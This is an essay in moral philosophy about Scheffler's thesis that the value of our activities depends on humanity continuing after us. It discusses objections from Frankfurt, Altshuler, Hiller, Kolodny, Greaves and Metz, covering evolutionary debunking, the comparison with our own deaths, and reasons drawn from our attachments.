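Natural selection could explain what caused our wish for humanity to continue, but the explanation would need more detail. Traits usually spread by helping individuals and their relatives to reproduce, so it is easy to see why people would evolve to want children who outlive them, but harder to see why a childless person would evolve to mind if humanity died out in three hundred years. Perhaps the wish is a by-product of concern for children and neighbours.

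Even a complete evolutionary explanation of our wish for humanity to continue would not show that the wish is selfish. Parental love may have evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but a mother sitting up with a feverish baby is not thinking about her genes. Frankfurt's doubt about altruism therefore has to rest on his argument that we need other people, not on the origin of the wish.

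Scheffler makes a similar point in his first lecture, when he discusses our wish for a personal tie to the future, which we satisfy partly by expecting people we love to outlive us. He expects some readers to reply that evolution easily explains why people want biological descendants, and he calls such explanations "doubly irrelevant" to his argument. First, friends and others who are not our descendants can also give us this tie. Second, he is interested only in the fact that we have the desire and in how it relates to our other attitudes. An evolutionary explanation would not make the desire any less genuine, just as it would not show that parental love "is not really love". He does not extend this argument to the wish for humanity as a whole to continue, but the same reasoning applies.

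Frankfurt could agree that the desire is genuine and still doubt that it is any evidence of what is valuable. That would be a problem for Scheffler, who thinks we would see humanity's approaching end as a reason why other things mattered less. If natural selection would have made us see it that way whether or not it was a good reason, our reaction is poor evidence that the value of our activities depends on the future. Our confidence in what we do might still depend on expecting successors, as Scheffler's attitudinal thesis states, but we would have less reason to accept his evaluative and justificatory theses.

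Scheffler also compares the desire with our perceptual abilities, since an evolutionary explanation of those abilities does not show that they are unreal. The comparison does not help him with this problem, because good eyesight helped our ancestors by showing them dangers such as cliffs, so its origin gives us some reason to trust it. It is hard to see how they could have benefited from being right about whether their work would have less value if humanity ended.

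### Frankfurt's own theory of love

Frankfurt cannot easily use evolution to discredit the desire for humanity to continue, because he had traced parental love to natural selection in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) without thinking any less of it. He treated parental love as one of the purest kinds because parents do not base it on any benefit they expect from their children, as The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love* explains. He also thought that his love gave his children their special worth to him. "It is not because I have noticed their value," he wrote, that he loved them as he did.

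In the same book Frankfurt held that love is a source of reasons. A father who learns that his daughter is ill has a reason to cancel his meetings, and he does not first have to prove that she is more valuable than other children. If natural selection can give us love that provides reasons, it could also give us a concern for humanity that provides them. That concern would not rest on an earlier judgement about humanity's value that evolution could have distorted.

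This defence does not cover every evolved desire. Many people would gladly lose their craving for sugar, and few would say that it gives them a good reason to eat another doughnut. The wish for humanity to continue would have to be more like parental love, which we would want to keep even if we knew where it came from. People who refused the pill for indifference would meet that condition.

The evolutionary challenge is a bigger problem for Scheffler than for Frankfurt because Scheffler thinks that valuing a thing includes believing that it is valuable, and we can always ask whether a belief has a trustworthy origin. Frankfurt rejects this account of valuing towards the end of his commentary (pp. 140–141). If he is right, an evolutionary origin does little to discredit our concern for humanity. But he then has to accept that a person who does not care about humanity's future may be making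 no mistake.

### Whether the comparison with our own deaths is fair

Scheffler claims that future strangers matter more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. This claim does not depend on where our concern came from. Altshuler regards it as the book's central conclusion and notes that Scheffler returns to it in his responses (pp. 177–181).

In his first lecture, Scheffler considers the objection that we may be calm about the deaths of everyone now alive because society will carry on, and that we would naturally be alarmed if it were going to end. He replies that this only redescribes the concern, because "the end of society" in the infertility scenario is the absence of new people.

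Altshuler has a better objection. He argues that Scheffler compares shocking news about humanity with something we have always known, that each of us will die. The equivalent news for an individual would be that she was about to die, and such news does undermine people's projects. A woman with a year to live may well abandon a seven-year degree. Alternatively, we could imagine immortals who suddenly found out that they were going to die. Altshuler suggests that one of them might have planned to document the extinction of every star as it happened, and would have to give up.

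Scheffler, following Bernard Williams, thinks that immortality would make our lives pointless. Altshuler answers that this would show only that *our* projects do not suit an endless life, not that immortals would have no projects to lose, since we have no idea what they might want to do. Our projects are adapted to mortality, so it is no surprise that they can continue after we die but not without people to succeed us. Altshuler concludes that the afterlife matters to us, but that we have no basis for saying it matters *more* than our own survival.

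Scheffler can keep a narrower claim about motivation, since most of us work cheerfully even though we know we will die. But this cheerfulness is weak evidence about how selfish we are. A man who years ago gave up hope of walking again may be cheerful and still want to walk more than anything else.

Altshuler also thinks our concern for the afterlife is largely a concern for ourselves. He draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that survival is a matter of degree. Parfit expected that after his death people would remember his life, have thoughts influenced by his, and act on his advice, and his death came to seem less bad to him. Altshuler suggests that we want to leave traces because we want to survive in this limited way, whether or not it counts as real survival. This would support Frankfurt's doubt about altruism. It explains less convincingly why we care about people so distant that nothing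 of us will reach them, and Altshuler allows that we may have other reasons for caring about the afterlife.

### Apples and oranges

Hiller attacks the same comparison with a numerical example. A traveller sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges 100, and having neither 0, because she would die. If the apples go bad, she loses 10, and if the oranges then go bad, she loses another 100. These losses may make the oranges look ten times as valuable as the apples.

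But the apples alone would also have kept her alive, so having only the apples is worth 100 too. If the oranges had gone bad first, the same subtraction would have made the apples look ten times as valuable. We cannot work out what each fruit is worth by adding and subtracting this way, because each can replace the other. Either one alone is worth 100, but both together are worth 110, not 200.

Hiller thinks Scheffler makes the same mistake. In the analogy, the apples stand for very long lives for everyone now alive, and the oranges for future generations.

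| Fruit | Value to the traveller | Human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Apples and oranges | 110 | We live on indefinitely and new generations follow |
| Oranges only | 100 | We die as usual and new generations follow |
| Apples only | 100 | We live on indefinitely and nobody new is born |
| Neither | 0 | We die as usual and nobody new is born |

We already live without the prospect of living on indefinitely, and the infertility scenario takes away future generations as well. Our horror at having neither does not show which we value more. To compare them, we would have to consider a world in which we lived on and nobody new was born. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would prefer that world to ours. Scheffler's choice between an earlier death and a longer life as the last human being does not settle the matter, because in Hiller's world we would keep all our friends.

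One could object that fruit only keeps us alive, whereas we value people for themselves, and things we value for themselves are harder to replace. Hiller replies that future people are replaceable in one respect, because nobody thinks it a tragedy if one set of people is born in the next century instead of another set with equally good lives. The people we love now are not replaceable in this way, which gives us some reason to value the present generation at least as much as future ones.

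The two goods could also replace each other in practice. If everyone now alive lived for many thousands of years, a cure for cancer would be worth finding and a composer would always have listeners. This fits Frankfurt's suggestion that we need other people, whether they live now or later.

Scheffler could answer that such long lives would be worth much less than Hiller supposes. In his third lecture he argues that love, work and creativity have the value they do because of their place in lives that end. Niko Kolodny disputes this in his commentary. According to the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), he argues that an endless life could have endless stages, immortals could still face injury and loss, and things other than time can be scarce. Hiller's example also requires lives only as long as we expect humanity to last, not endless ones.

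In the same notes, Kolodny is sympathetic to part of Scheffler's conclusion. He believes that if we could choose, we would sincerely think we had stronger reasons to save humanity than to save ourselves. But he too suggests that this concern for humanity may ultimately be egoistic.

Hiller also criticizes the more modest claim that we care about others at all, suggesting that we may want to belong to something larger than ourselves only because our lives are so short. Even if that explains why we have the desire, it could still be a desire for other people to live and do well. A man may make friends because he is lonely and come to care about them for their own sake.

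### Reasons that come from our attachments

Scheffler turned from how much we care about later generations to why we should in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). He does not base his answer on a general duty to produce as much welfare as possible. He starts from things we already value and describes four kinds of reason for wanting humanity to survive and flourish:

- **Love.** People who love humanity have reason to want it to continue.
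- **Interest.** We want to live worthwhile lives, and if Scheffler is right, the value of much that we do depends on there being people after us.
- **Value.** To value something is partly to want it to last, so people who value choral singing have reason to want there to be singers in the next century.
- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on us for their existence and living conditions, and we depend on them for our confidence in what we do.

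In 2015 Scheffler presented draft material for the book in lectures at Oxford. He used the example of an antique rug that has been in someone's family for generations. If she values the rug, she has reasons to look after it that she does not have for other rugs, even equally good ones. Scheffler thinks our concern for humanity's future is similar, because it grows out of attachment to a human world we already know. It does not require us to calculate how much value future lives would add to the universe.

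The philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler largely points out that future generations already matter to us, when the question is whether they should. She also finds it distasteful to give our own interest in a worthwhile life much weight compared with the happiness of an enormous number of future people. As Hiller notes, Greaves argues that the best of Scheffler's arguments are closer to classical utilitarianism than he supposes.

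Frankfurt would have had less reason to make the first of these complaints, because on his theory of love, a person who loves humanity needs no further proof that its future should matter to her. Scheffler comes close to Frankfurt's view because he relies so much on existing attachments.

Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, also prefers attachment as an explanation. He takes Scheffler's main argument in the earlier book to be that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to humanity's future well-being. Many critics had replied that helping ourselves or people we love would be enough. Metz argues that our attachment to humanity supports Scheffler's conclusion better than anything we contribute to it. A football supporter can care about her club's future without playing for it, and a man with no children and no lasting achievements can care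 about humanity's future in the same way.

Attachment to humanity explains why its end would be a terrible loss to people who love it, but does not so easily explain why their other activities would lose value. For example, a woman who loved humanity would have good reason to grieve, but Scheffler would need a further argument to show that she also had reason to stop playing the cello.
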